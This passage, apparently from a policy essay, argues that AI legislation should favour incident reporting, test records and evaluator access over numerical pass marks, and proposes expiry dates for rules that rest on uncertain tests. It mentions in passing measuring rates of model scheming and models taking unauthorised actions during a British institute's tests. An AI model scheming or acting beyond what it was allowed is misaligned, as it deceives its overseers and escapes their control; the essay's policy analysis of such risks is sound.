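The case for waiting is stronger for numerical pass marks than for other rules. If a legislature set an acceptable rate of scheming today, it would rely on tests that may be wrong. Duties to report incidents, keep test records or give evaluators access do not depend on those tests being right, and would help researchers improve them. There have been smaller accidents to learn from, including the break-in at Hugging Face and the unauthorised actions during the British institute's tests. California's definition of a reportable incident is too narrow to cover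 some of these, and widening it would not require knowing what makes a model safe.

If a rule rests on an uncertain test, an expiry date would limit the damage should the test prove to be a bad one. Florida already puts expiry dates on local amendments to its building code. An AI test could lapse after a year unless the regulator showed that the test's results had predicted how models behaved in use. The regulator would need to have a replacement ready, or developers would have a reason to let the old test lapse.
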